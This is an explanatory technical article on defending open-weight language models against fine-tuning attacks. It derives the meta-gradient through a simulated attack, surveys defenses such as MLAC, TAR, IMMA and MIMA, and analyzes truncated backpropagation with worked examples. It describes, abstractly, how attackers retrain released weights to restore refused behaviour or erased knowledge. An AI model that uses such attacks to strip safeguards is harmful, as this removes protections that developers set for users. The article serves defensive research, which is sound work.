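# Approximating the gradient through a simulated fine-tuning attack in tamper-resistance training

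## The gradient a defense needs, and a small example

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. China has embraced such models, and researchers say this is closing its gap in AI capability with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

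Before release, a developer usually trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to lack certain hazardous knowledge. Anyone who holds the weights can try to restore the suppressed behavior or knowledge by training the model further on harmful data, which is called a fine-tuning attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces the PATCHER defense, cites earlier work in which ten harmful prompt–response pairs were enough to make a model give harmful answers. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every update afterwards and decides when to stop.

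A developer can run the attack on its own model first. OpenAI did this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how bad the worst case was. Tamper-resistance training makes such a simulated attack part of the model's own training. The defender attacks a copy of the model, checks how the copy behaves, and then changes the original weights so that the same attack would produce a safer model. To know which change to make, the defender needs a gradient that takes a lot of compute to calculate, so most defenses estimate it.

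### The defender's two-level problem

Write θ for the weights that the defender will release and θ_K for the weights after K steps of simulated attack. The attacker lowers an attack loss, L_att, usually the cross-entropy on harmful examples, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the harmful answers. The defender has a loss of its own, L_def, and wants it to be low at θ_K. The defender's problem is then

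minimize over θ:  λ · L_def(θ_K) + L_keep(θ),

where L_keep is low when the released model still does its ordinary work well, and λ sets how much the defender cares about the attacked model. The problem has two levels because θ_K is itself the outcome of an optimization that starts from θ.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, trained a small text classifier this way using their MLAC method. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to large language models with their TAR method. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses by the form of their training loss and placed six under this look-ahead pattern, one of them only in part. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) applies the pattern to image-generating diffusion models by adding a weighted post-attack loss to a preservation loss.

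The second term is needed because, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, a defender could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, which would leave the model useless. They also limit the attacker to a reasonable compute budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers who spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pre-training, since those attackers could train their own model.

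L_def is only a proxy for resistance, the defender's actual goal. Resistance is how little harmful behavior or knowledge a stated attack recovers. Researchers often measure it by counting harmful answers after the attack, but a count has no usable gradient, so PATCHER, for instance, uses the cross-entropy on safe answers instead. Even a perfect solution of the two-level problem could therefore leave more harmful answers than the defender wants.

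### Deriving the meta-gradient

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, measuring how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. A Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of a map from one list of numbers to another. Here the map is the attack, which turns the starting weights θ into the attacked weights θ_K, so the attack Jacobian describes how θ_K changes when θ changes slightly.

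The defender can influence θ_K only by editing θ, because the attacker produces θ_K by fine-tuning from θ. The defender therefore needs the gradient of L_def(θ_K) with respect to θ, known as the meta-gradient.

Suppose that the attack is plain gradient descent with learning rate η:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇L_att(θ_k).

Now run the attack twice, once from θ and once from θ plus a small edit δ_0, and write δ_k for the difference between the two runs after k steps. With H_k for the Hessian of the attack loss at θ_k, the attack gradients of the two runs differ by about H_kδ_k. Subtracting one run from the other gives

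δ_{k+1} = δ_k − ηH_kδ_k = (I − ηH_k)δ_k,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. After K steps,

δ_K = (I − ηH_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_1)(I − ηH_0)δ_0.

The product of matrices in this line is the attack Jacobian. The edit changes the defense loss by the inner product of ∇L_def(θ_K) with δ_K. To express that change in terms of δ_0, move the Jacobian to the other side of the inner product, which transposes it. Hessians are symmetric, so the transpose only reverses the order of the factors, and the meta-gradient g is

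g = (I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) ⋯ (I − ηH_{K−1}) ∇L_def(θ_K).

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) derive the same product in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, but their aim is to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector ∇L_def(θ_K) is the direction in which the defense loss rises fastest at the attacked weights. The matrix next to it carries that vector back through the last attack step, the next matrix carries it through the step before, and so on back to θ. In each matrix, the identity term I accounts for the edit to the weights, which persists through the step because the attacker adds its update to the existing weights. The term −ηH_k accounts for the change in the attacker's step, since the attack gradient is different at the edited weights.

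Attackers often use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step. This makes the factors more complicated, but they still form a chain. Other two-level problems have extra terms. In *Optimization Encoders* (2026), the inner optimization adjusts separate variables while the network's weights stay fixed. Those weights directly affect every inner step, so each step adds a second term containing a mixed derivative. In a fine-tuning attack, θ matters only as the starting point, so there are no terms beyond the chain of (I − ηH_k) factors.

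Computing g exactly takes curvature information from every point that the attack passes through, which is where the expense comes from.

### Three directions

An example small enough to solve by hand shows what the factors do. Let the attack loss be quadratic in three independent directions, with curvatures 5, 0.1 and −0.5:

L_att = ½(5x² + 0.1y² − 0.5z²).

The attacker uses η = 0.1 and takes K = 20 steps. The defense loss is x + y + z, so its gradient is (1, 1, 1) everywhere. Because the directions are independent, each matrix reduces to three numbers, one per direction, each equal to 1 − η × (the curvature in that direction).

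| Direction | Curvature | Factor per step | Factor after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (x) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Second (y) | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.818 |
| Third (z) | −0.5 | 1.05 | 2.653 |

The last column, multiplied by (1, 1, 1), is the exact meta-gradient: about (0.000001, 0.818, 2.653).

The attack loss curves steeply along the first direction. Two attack runs that start a distance of 1 apart in that direction are 0.5 apart after one step, 0.25 apart after two, and about a millionth apart after twenty. Both runs end near the minimum regardless of where they began, so the attacker unintentionally erases whatever the defender changed in that direction. The loss is nearly flat along the second direction, so 82% of an edit there survives the attack.

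The third direction is a ridge. The loss falls away on either side, more steeply further from the top, so a run that starts further out moves further at each step. The gap between two runs grows by 5% a step, and after twenty steps it is 2.65 times its original size.

Before any attack, moving one unit against the gradient along any of the three directions lowers the defense loss by exactly 1. When the loss is measured after the attack instead, the same move lowers it by 2.65 along the third direction and by a millionth along the first. A defender who tests only the released weights can't see this difference, and so has no reason to prefer the third direction to the first.

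Ridges do occur in real models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the curvature of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found very large negative values. The estimate used ordinary encyclopedia text and only ten iterations of the estimation method, so it is weak evidence about the curvature of an attack loss on harmful data. The example is also simpler than any real network. Its curvature is the same everywhere, whereas H_k changes along a real attack path and the directions mix. Its attack loss also decreases without limit along the ridge, which can only be true locally.

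### Measuring a wrong gradient

Let ĝ be an estimate of g. There are two common ways to say how far off it is:

relative error = ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

cosine similarity = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

Relative error measures errors in both length and direction, and is 0 for a perfect estimate. Cosine similarity measures only direction. It is 1 when ĝ and g point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In practice ĝ also varies with the random batch of data used to compute it. Averaging over many batches removes that noise but leaves the bias, which is the difference between ĝ's expected value and g. The example has no randomness, so any error in it is bias.

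Relative error and cosine can disagree badly. An estimate of 2g has a relative error of 1 and a cosine of 1. The estimate (0, 0.818, 0), which gets the second direction right but misses the ridge, has a slightly smaller relative error, 0.96, and a cosine of only 0.29. Granziol and Juarev got similar numbers when they tested a popular shortcut that ignores curvature between different layers of a network. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, curvature products computed with the shortcut had a mean relative error of 0.94 and a mean cosine of 0.31. On a DeepSeek coding model that they had fine-tuned, the figures were 1.21 and 0.004, so on average the direction was no better than a random one.

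A cosine of 0.29 is low but enough to make progress. If the defender takes a step of size α against ĝ, the post-attack defense loss changes by about −α(ĝ · g), plus a remainder that shrinks with α². When the inner product ĝ · g is positive, the first term outweighs the remainder for small enough α, and the loss goes down. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026), a review of optimization with inexact information, shows that an estimate with a positive inner product can be rescaled until its relative error is below 1, so a different step size can correct for a wrong length. Conversely, a relative error σ below 1 guarantees a cosine of at least √(1 − σ²), and hence a positive inner product. PATCHER's error analysis uses relative error in this way and takes the measure from *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations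 in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019).

The guarantee is limited. It covers only one small step, and for steps of equal length the gain is proportional to the cosine, so a defender following (0, 0.818, 0) gets 29% of the available improvement each time. It also assumes that the error shrinks as the true gradient shrinks. Berahas and colleagues show that an error of fixed size generally limits how close to an optimum the method is guaranteed to get.

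The remaining reason is the capability term, L_keep. Training settles where the gradients of the post-attack term and L_keep balance, so a biased ĝ changes where it settles. In the example, an estimate that puts substantial weight on the first direction would make the defender give up ordinary capability for edits that the attacker then erases. This could happen even if the estimate's inner product with g were positive throughout training.

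### A bad estimate, or the wrong attack

So far g has been the meta-gradient of the simulated attack. The real attacker will run T steps instead of K, probably on other data and with other settings. If g_real is the meta-gradient of that attack, the defender's total error splits in two:

ĝ − g_real = (ĝ − g) + (g − g_real).

The term ĝ − g is estimator error, which comes from differentiating the simulated attack inaccurately. The term g − g_real is attack mismatch, which comes from simulating an attack that differs from the real one. Better differentiation reduces only the estimator error. Because the two terms can partly cancel, a more accurate estimator does not always bring ĝ closer to g_real.

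The harm from a mismatch between the simulated and real attacks depends on the kind of mismatch. If the defender in the example computes g exactly but the real attacker doubles the learning rate to 0.2, the factors per step become 0, 0.98 and 1.1, and g_real is (0, 0.668, 6.727). The defender's relative error is now 0.60, but the cosine is 0.98, so its gradient still points in nearly the right direction. If the attacker's data instead swap the curvatures of the first and third directions, g_real is (2.653, 0.818, 0.000001), and the cosine drops to 0.09 because the defender has put most of its effort into edits that this attacker erases.

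Published explanations of why defenses fail emphasize different parts of this split. Zloczower and colleagues point to mismatch, arguing that all fifteen defenses in their survey rest on a limited model of the attacker, who sees the released weights and can then train past whatever the defender planned for. That objection would hold even if the defender had a perfect gradient. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* covers both parts. It measures relative error against the meta-gradient of the test-time attack, and separately bounds the error from leaving out the attack Jacobian and the error from simulating too few steps. Its analysis gives the simulated and real attackers the same data and learning rate, so attack length is the only mismatch its bound covers.

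## Backpropagating through the whole simulated attack

The most direct way to get the meta-gradient is to treat the simulated attack as one long computation and differentiate all of it. Apart from rounding error, the resulting gradient is exact for the simulated attack. Automatic differentiation software can compute it with little extra code, because every attack step is a sequence of elementary operations with known derivatives. The main difficulty is memory use, which grows with the length of the attack.

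Automatic differentiation software can run in forward or reverse mode. Forward mode follows a small change in the inputs through to the outputs. Each pass covers one direction of change, so a defender with 8 billion starting weights would need 8 billion passes to get the full gradient. Reverse mode starts from a single output and finds its derivative with respect to every input in one backward pass. It is the practical choice here because the defense loss is a single number. However, it uses the intermediate values in the reverse of the order the attack produced them, so the defender has to store or recompute them.

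### One backward pass

The defender first runs the K attack steps, saving the weights θ_0, …, θ_{K−1} and the batch of data used at each step. It then computes v_K = ∇L_def(θ_K) and works backward from k = K−1 to k = 0:

v_k = v_{k+1} − ηH_k v_{k+1}.

Each line applies one factor (I − ηH_k) of the attack Jacobian, and the last vector, v_0, is the meta-gradient g. The backward pass needs the saved weights because H_k is the curvature at θ_k, and later attack steps have overwritten θ_k.

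For a model with 8 billion weights, H_k has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. But the recursion only uses the product of H_k with a vector v, which can be computed efficiently. One way is to take the inner product of ∇L_att(θ_k) with v, holding v fixed. This gives a single number whose gradient with respect to θ_k is H_k v. The software therefore backpropagates twice, the second time through the first backward pass, and must store intermediate values from both.

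A second way to compute H_k v uses the fact that it is also the rate at which the attack gradient changes as θ_k moves in the direction v. Forward mode can compute this rate exactly by carrying a rate of change alongside each number in the gradient calculation. It can discard these numbers as it goes, which saves memory. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reports that every open-source codebase they checked used the first way, which takes more memory. Their method, MixFlow-MG, switches to the second by changing a few lines of code, and the gradient stays exact.

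At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB, so 64 saved copies take about 1 TB. Activations, the intermediate values inside the network, add to this and usually take much more space than the weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that storing every intermediate value would take terabytes even for training a small classifier of handwritten digits.

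### What Adam adds

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient, and u, the average squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters mostly in the first steps, an Adam step is

m_{k+1} = β₁m_k + (1 − β₁)∇L_att(θ_k)

u_{k+1} = β₂u_k + (1 − β₂)∇L_att(θ_k)²

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η m_{k+1} / (√u_{k+1} + ε).

The squares, roots and divisions apply to each weight separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

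An edit to θ changes the first attack gradient, and the averages carry that change into later steps. The backward pass therefore tracks three vectors, the sensitivities of the defense loss to θ_k, m_k and u_k. It starts with ∇L_def(θ_K) for the weights and zeros for the two averages, since the defense loss doesn't depend on their final values. At each step it combines the three vectors into one vector r, the sensitivity of the defense loss to that step's attack gradient, and adds H_k r to the sensitivity for the weights. With plain gradient descent, r is −ηv_{k+1}, which gives the earlier recursion.

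So Adam still needs only one Hessian-vector product per step, but the defender saves three numbers per weight instead of one. At 2 bytes each, this increases the storage from 1 TB to 3 TB.

Adam also makes the attack respond unevenly to edits to θ. With bias correction, its first step for each weight is close to η times the sign of that weight's gradient. A tiny edit to θ therefore hardly changes the step for most weights, but it can reverse the step where the gradient is almost zero.

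### Trading memory for computation

Checkpointing saves only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. The usual first measure is to keep the weights and optimizer state from every attack step but recompute the activations one step at a time. Peak memory then includes the activations from one step instead of all K.

A defender can also save the weights at fewer steps. In a 64-step attack, it could save them every eight steps, then rerun the last eight steps from the nearest saved copy, differentiate through them, delete the recomputed weights and move to the previous eight steps. This needs at most 16 copies of the model at a time, or about 256 GB in the example above, and requires roughly one extra run of the attack. The rerun must use the same data in the same order and the same random numbers, or it will produce different weights.

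Engstrom and colleagues introduce REPLAY, an algorithm that repeats this splitting inside each segment. With k segments at each level, storage grows as k·log_k(K) and the number of extra runs grows as log_k(K). They used it to differentiate through thousands of training steps on models of up to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model, so each saved state was much smaller than the model. They were choosing training data and learning rates rather than starting weights, but the backward pass through the steps is the same.

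Kemaev and colleagues tested larger models over much shorter runs. Their main scaling test used models from 44 million to 16 billion parameters with two inner steps, and other tests used up to eight. In one task, they learned the starting weights, as a defender does. Combined with checkpointing inside the network, MixFlow-MG reduced activation memory by a factor of about 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on Google's TPU chips. Total peak memory fell by a factor of only 4 to 6, because the method doesn't shrink the saved weights and optimizer states.

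Those saved states matter more for a tamper-resistance defense because the simulated attack is longer. With standard differentiation and two steps, activations took 5 to 10 times as much memory as the saved states for the larger models. A 64-step attack has 32 times as many steps to save, so the saved states would take more memory than the activations. As remedies, Kemaev and colleagues suggest logarithmic checkpointing or spreading the states over many devices.

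Neither group differentiated through dozens of updates to all the weights of a multi-billion-parameter model. A well-equipped developer could probably do it with the methods above, but it would still take a lot of computation. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that backpropagating through a backward pass takes two to three times as much computation as the backward pass itself. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, which would double the storage figures given here, and lacks the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training. A defender would have to repeat the whole computation for every update to θ.

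### MLAC and the depth of the simulated attack

MLAC, the first defense of this kind, avoided the memory problem by using a very small model, the text encoder BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues used a set of professional biographies and wanted the model to remain good at identifying a person's profession but be hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns in the biographies with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized model could learn the gender task from ten examples.

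Each of the 50,000 meta-steps ran a simulated attack, such as K steps of Adam on the gender task. MLAC measured the gender loss on a separate batch at every step of the attack and averaged the results. The defender changed the starting weights to raise this average while keeping the profession loss low. To keep the attack strong, MLAC also trained the simulated attacker's learning rate and the initial weights of its output layer to lower the average gender loss.

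Averaging the loss over the steps needs only one backward pass. When the pass reaches θ_k, the software adds the gradient of the loss at θ_k to the vector it is propagating backward.

A model can have a high loss on a two-way classification task by always giving the wrong label, but it then still contains all the information that the attacker wants. MLAC therefore refitted a simple linear adjustment to the model's outputs before measuring the loss, so that flipping the labels no longer raised it. This improved blocking modestly.

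Henderson and colleagues implemented the two levels with `higher`, a library for differentiating through training loops. By default, `higher` keeps the record needed to backpropagate through the optimizer's steps, according to its reference page, *Top-Level Functions*. MLAC's published algorithm measures losses after adaptation and differentiates them with respect to the starting weights. With the library's default setting, the resulting gradient includes the second-order terms, which contain H_k.

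For the test, the attacker had between 20 and 200 labeled examples and ran 50 fine-tuning trials per search, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and which layers to freeze. The attacker chose the best settings using the evaluation data, which worked in the attacker's favor. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different data and random seeds.

With no simulated attack (K = 0) and no output adjustment, the defense had no apparent effect on the attacker's results. With K = 16, the attacker did about as well as if it had started from a randomly initialized model, even with up to 1,000 training steps. "Near-random" performance here means matching that random model, which differs from guessing because the random model also learns something from the examples. The protected model still classified professions well. After fine-tuning on that task it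 beat ordinary BERT-tiny, though it had the advantage of training on professions during the defense.

The experiment is good evidence that simulating an attack helped, at least on one small classifier, but it doesn't show that the exact gradient helped. Raising K from 0 to 16 changed the weights at which MLAC measured the loss and added sixteen factors to the attack Jacobian. Separating the two effects would require holding K at 16 and comparing the full meta-gradient with an estimate that leaves out the Jacobian. Henderson and colleagues varied K but not the estimator, so an estimate that takes less compute might have worked as well.

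### Immunized image models

Defenses for text-to-image models use the same two-level problem, called "immunization". The goal is to release weights that users can't easily fine-tune to imitate a particular artist's style or generate an object that the developer has erased.

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) is a defense that approximates the attack with a single gradient step, starting each time from the previous round's adapted weights. Where the attack modifies the model's own weights, IMMA copies the adapted values into the model. It then takes a gradient step that raises the attacker's loss, treating the adapted weights as fixed. The algorithm as written therefore doesn't differentiate through the attack, even though it is meant to solve a bilevel problem. For the copied weights, training amounts to alternating attacker and defender steps.

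This was enough to block some short attacks. In one test, the attacker used 20 images and low-rank adapters to restore an erased object. For gas pumps, a classifier recognized the object in 63.4% of the attacked model's images without IMMA and in none with it, but IMMA also lowered accuracy on the other objects from 62.7% to 39.8%. For churches, IMMA lowered accuracy on the erased object from 73.4% to 11.8% and on the other objects from 82.3% to 70.0%.

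The successor method, MIMA, does backpropagate through the attack. It is the subject of Zheng and Yeh, in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*. MIMA takes one attack step for each of several concepts, all from the same starting weights, and merges the resulting models into one. For most weights, merging means averaging. For some weights in the layers that connect text to image, it means solving a small optimization problem whose solution is also differentiable. The defender then backpropagates through the merge and through each attack step. For the averaged weights, with N concepts and attack learning rate η, the meta-gradient is

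g = (1/N) Σₙ (I − ηH⁽ⁿ⁾) ∇L_def(θ′),

where θ′ is the merged model and H⁽ⁿ⁾ is the Hessian of the attack loss for concept n at the starting weights.

Zheng and Yeh measured how much immunization reduced the similarity between an attacked model's images and the target style. Averaged over ten groups of artists and three similarity measures, MIMA's reduction was 18.95 percentage points larger than that of a version of IMMA trained on all the concepts together. MIMA differs from that baseline in its merging step as well as its gradient, so the gain can't be attributed to the second-order terms. With one attack step per concept, each path also has only one Hessian factor, so the problems that arise over longer attacks have little chance to arise here.

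### When the exact gradient is a poor guide

Over a long attack, the product of the (I − ηH_k) factors can become very large along any direction whose curvature c is negative, or high enough that ηc exceeds 2. On the ridge in the three-direction example, the factor of 2.65 would grow to about 23 after 64 steps and about 17,000 after 200. A few such directions can then make up nearly all of the meta-gradient.

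These large numbers may be correct. The derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal edit to θ, so it should be large if the attack greatly magnifies small differences. But the defender takes finite steps, and the derivative may be accurate only over a tiny range.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, demonstrated this on a loss with two valleys. They ran gradient descent with momentum and plotted the final loss against the momentum setting. The curve was smooth after a few steps, but after many steps it had near-vertical jumps where a slight change in momentum sent the run into the other valley. Next to a jump, the exact gradient can be huge and still give almost no information about the loss on the other side. They saw similar behavior in a small neural network trained with Adam for just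 40 steps, where learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to very different final weights.

This sensitivity also makes the gradient noisy, because different data batches or starting points produce very different gradients. Metz and colleagues compared backpropagation with evolution strategies, a method that estimates a gradient using only the loss at randomly perturbed parameters. Both methods gave unbiased gradient estimates for the same smoothed loss. The variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies early in training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher by the end.

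An unbiased estimate of the meta-gradient can still train badly. Suppose the true value of one component is +1, but its estimate is −1 on 99% of batches and +199 on the other 1%. The estimate averages +1, so it is unbiased, but most updates go in the wrong direction and a few are enormous. Developers commonly limit the size of updates to keep training stable. If the defender clips this estimate to between −1 and 1, its average becomes −0.98, which has the wrong sign. The defender would do better with a biased estimate that consistently points in roughly the right direction.

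How much this matters for tamper resistance depends on the attack. When the learning rate η is small, gradients along a direction with constant curvature −c grow by a factor of about e^(ηcK) over K steps, so a short attack or a low learning rate limits the growth. MLAC trained successfully through 16 steps. The evidence of severe explosions comes mainly from training networks from scratch, usually with higher learning rates than fine-tuning. It doesn't establish how long an attack on a large language model can be before exact gradients become useless.

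Engstrom and colleagues met the problem even though their algorithm, REPLAY, computes gradients exactly. For standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they changed the training procedure to make its outcome respond more smoothly. To measure smoothness, they trained an image classifier three times, shifting the training data by the same amount in the same random direction between runs, and checked whether the final weights kept moving the same way. Wider networks, a smaller final output and normalization placed before the activation functions all improved this measure but slightly reduced accuracy. The smoother procedures also gave gradients that worked better for optimization.

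A defender can smooth its simulated attack in a similar way but can't make the real attacker use the smoother procedure. Engstrom and colleagues measured a comparable mismatch when they used their gradients to corrupt 2.5% of a classifier's training images. The corrupted images lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points under the smoothed training procedure they were designed for, and by 10.2 points under a standard one.

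## Shorter attacks and truncated backpropagation

A defender who lacks the resources to differentiate through a whole attack can shorten either the attack or the backward pass. Horizon truncation means simulating only K attack steps when a real attacker would take T, which may be far more. Backward truncation means simulating the full attack but backpropagating through only its last S steps.

Horizon truncation saves computation on both the attack and the backward pass. Backward truncation mainly saves memory, because the defender stores S sets of weights instead of K. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section, backpropagating through 5 of 64 steps cuts the stored weights from about 1 TB to 80 GB.

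Horizon truncation introduces a form of attack mismatch, because the defender can have the exact gradient for an attack that is too short. Backward truncation keeps the simulated attack at its intended length but introduces estimator error, because the gradient is inaccurate.

### A guarantee from hyperparameter tuning

The main theorem on backward truncation comes from Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. They studied problems such as hyperparameter tuning, where the outer variable φ might be a regularization strength or a set of weights on the training examples. Changing φ can alter every step of the inner training run, so the gradient of the outer loss is a sum with one term for each place where φ enters:

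Σ_{t=0}^{K} B_t (I − ηH_t)(I − ηH_{t+1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{K−1}) v.

Here v is the gradient of the outer loss at the final weights. B_0 describes how φ changes the starting weights, and each later B_t describes how φ directly changes the result of step t. The remaining factors carry that change through to the end of the run. Backward truncation keeps only the last S terms.

Every dropped term has to pass through all of the last S steps, and the theorem gives conditions under which those steps shrink it. The inner run uses plain gradient descent on a twice-differentiable loss. No curvature exceeds β in size, and η is at most 1/β. Along the last S steps the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction with curvature at least α > 0. Each of these steps then multiplies the length of any vector by at most 1 − ηα, and the error satisfies

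‖error‖ ≤ 2^{K−S+1} (1 − ηα)^S ‖v‖ M,

where M is the largest ‖B_t‖ among the dropped terms. The power of 2 covers the earlier steps, where the loss may not be convex and a step could at worst double a difference. If the loss is strongly convex everywhere, 1/(ηα) replaces the power of 2. In both cases the bound shrinks exponentially as S grows.

With K = 64 and S = 5, the power of 2 in the local version is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The bound is therefore informative only when S is close to K or the last steps contract very strongly.

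In practice, truncation did much better than this worst case. Shaban and colleagues gave random labels to about half of a digit classifier's 5,000 training examples, then learned a weight for each example to reduce the damage. Backpropagating through 5 of the 100 training steps gave 88.05% test accuracy, compared with 88.33% for all 100, and ran about twice as fast.

They also compared the two kinds of truncation on recognizing handwritten characters from one example each. After 15,000 outer updates, running 50 training steps and differentiating through only the last gave 97.7% accuracy. Running a single training step gave 96.6%, but each update took a quarter of the time. On the same task, the relative error fell exponentially with S when a regularizer held the weights near learned centers, but not without it. This suggests that the proof's convexity assumption also matters in practice.

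### Why the guarantee does not carry over

In a tamper-resistance defense, the outer variable θ enters only as the starting point of the attack, so B_0 is the identity and every later B_t is zero. The sum therefore reduces to its t = 0 term, which is the meta-gradient g. Backward truncation drops that term for any S, so the truncated gradient is exactly zero and gives the defender no training signal.

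This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the attack loss is strongly convex throughout, the attack erases the defender's edits and g has length at most (1 − ηα)^K ‖v‖. Approximating g by zero then gives a small absolute error, as the bound requires, but a relative error of 1.

Shaban and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the truncated gradient points in a direction that improves the outer loss. That proof requires each B_t to have full column rank, which a zero matrix doesn't have. Their strongest result, convergence to an exact stationary point, also requires that any direct effect of φ on the outer loss not work against its effect through training. They construct a problem that violates this condition, and truncated gradients never converge to a stationary point on it. The capability term L_keep(θ) is a direct effect of this kind.

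Strong convexity is also unlikely in a fine-tuning attack. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, point out that a model with more parameters than training examples typically has infinitely many optimal solutions, and its Hessian has directions of zero curvature. A fine-tuning attack usually has far more parameters than examples, with billions of weights and a few thousand harmful examples. The attack leaves edits along the flat directions intact, so they are among the directions a defender most wants to find.

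The defender can get a usable estimate by replacing the skipped Jacobians with the identity:

ĝ_S = (I − ηH_{K−S}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{K−1}) ∇L_def(θ_K).

This assumes that a small edit to θ would move θ_{K−S} by the same amount. In code, the defender computes θ_{K−S} − θ, treats it as a constant, and backpropagates through the remaining S steps. Setting S = K gives the exact gradient.

The error now comes entirely from the skipped steps. Write P for their product, (I − ηH_0) ⋯ (I − ηH_{K−S−1}). The exact gradient is g = Pĝ_S, so

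‖ĝ_S − g‖ ≤ ‖P − I‖ ‖ĝ_S‖ ≤ [(1 + ηβ)^{K−S} − 1] ‖ĝ_S‖.

The bracket is approximately ηβ(K − S) when that quantity is small. The identity is therefore a good substitute when the skipped steps have little curvature, and it is exact along flat directions. These conditions are nearly the opposite of the theorem's, which requires strong upward curvature to make the dropped terms negligible.

If the bracket is below 1, the inner product of ĝ_S with g is positive, so a small enough step makes progress. With ηβ = 0.01, for instance, the defender could skip up to 69 steps and keep this guarantee. An estimate can still be useful well beyond this limit.

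### Differentiating through five steps of twenty

In the three-direction example, the exact meta-gradient for the 20-step attack is about (0.000001, 0.818, 2.653). Backpropagating through only the last five steps gives (0.5⁵, 0.99⁵, 1.05⁵), or about (0.031, 0.951, 1.276).

| Steps differentiated (S) | Estimate | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.990, 1.050) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
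| 5 | (0.031, 0.951, 1.276) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10 | (0.001, 0.904, 1.629) | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 20 | (0.000, 0.818, 2.653) | 0 | 1 |

Five steps remove nearly all of the component along the steep first direction, where the attack erases edits fastest. They recover less than half of the slow growth along the ridge, so the gradient estimate is too small but points in nearly the right direction.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the length of the attack. If the attack lasts 64 steps and S stays at 5, the exact gradient along the ridge grows to about 23 while the estimate stays at 1.276. The cosine falls to 0.82 and the relative error rises to 0.94.

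Simulating only five steps and differentiating through all of them gives the same (0.031, 0.951, 1.276). The two truncations agree here because the defense loss is linear, so its gradient is (1, 1, 1) wherever the attack stops. With a curved defense loss, horizon truncation adds a second error because the defender evaluates its gradient at the wrong weights.

For example, let the defense loss be ½(x² + y² + z²) and let the attack start from (1, 1, 1). The exact meta-gradient after 20 steps is about (0, 0.669, 7.040). Backward truncation with S = 5 gives (0, 0.778, 3.386), with a relative error of 0.52 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. Simulating only five steps gives (0.001, 0.904, 1.629), with a relative error of 0.77 and a cosine similarity of 0.92. The short attack moves z only to 1.28, while the full attack moves it to 2.65, so the defender underestimates both the harm along the ridge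 and the benefit of an edit there.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* gives an error bound in which the term for missing steps is proportional to their number. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR became more robust as they lengthened its simulated attack.

### Short-horizon bias

Researchers who tune learning rates by gradient descent have studied the harm from short simulations in more detail. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used exact derivatives, so any failure came from the short horizon, not from errors in the derivatives. They fitted a learning-rate decay schedule for a small digit classifier. After 20,000 training steps, the schedule fitted to a 100-step horizon gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one fitted to 20,000 steps.

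They traced the cause using a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions with noisy gradients. Lowering the learning rate damps the noise along steep directions, which reduces the loss immediately, but it also nearly stops progress along shallow directions, which matters only later. After 250 steps, a schedule chosen to minimize the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.86, while a schedule optimized for the full run reached 4.25. The effect required both noise and unequal curvature; without noise, the one-step schedule was optimal.

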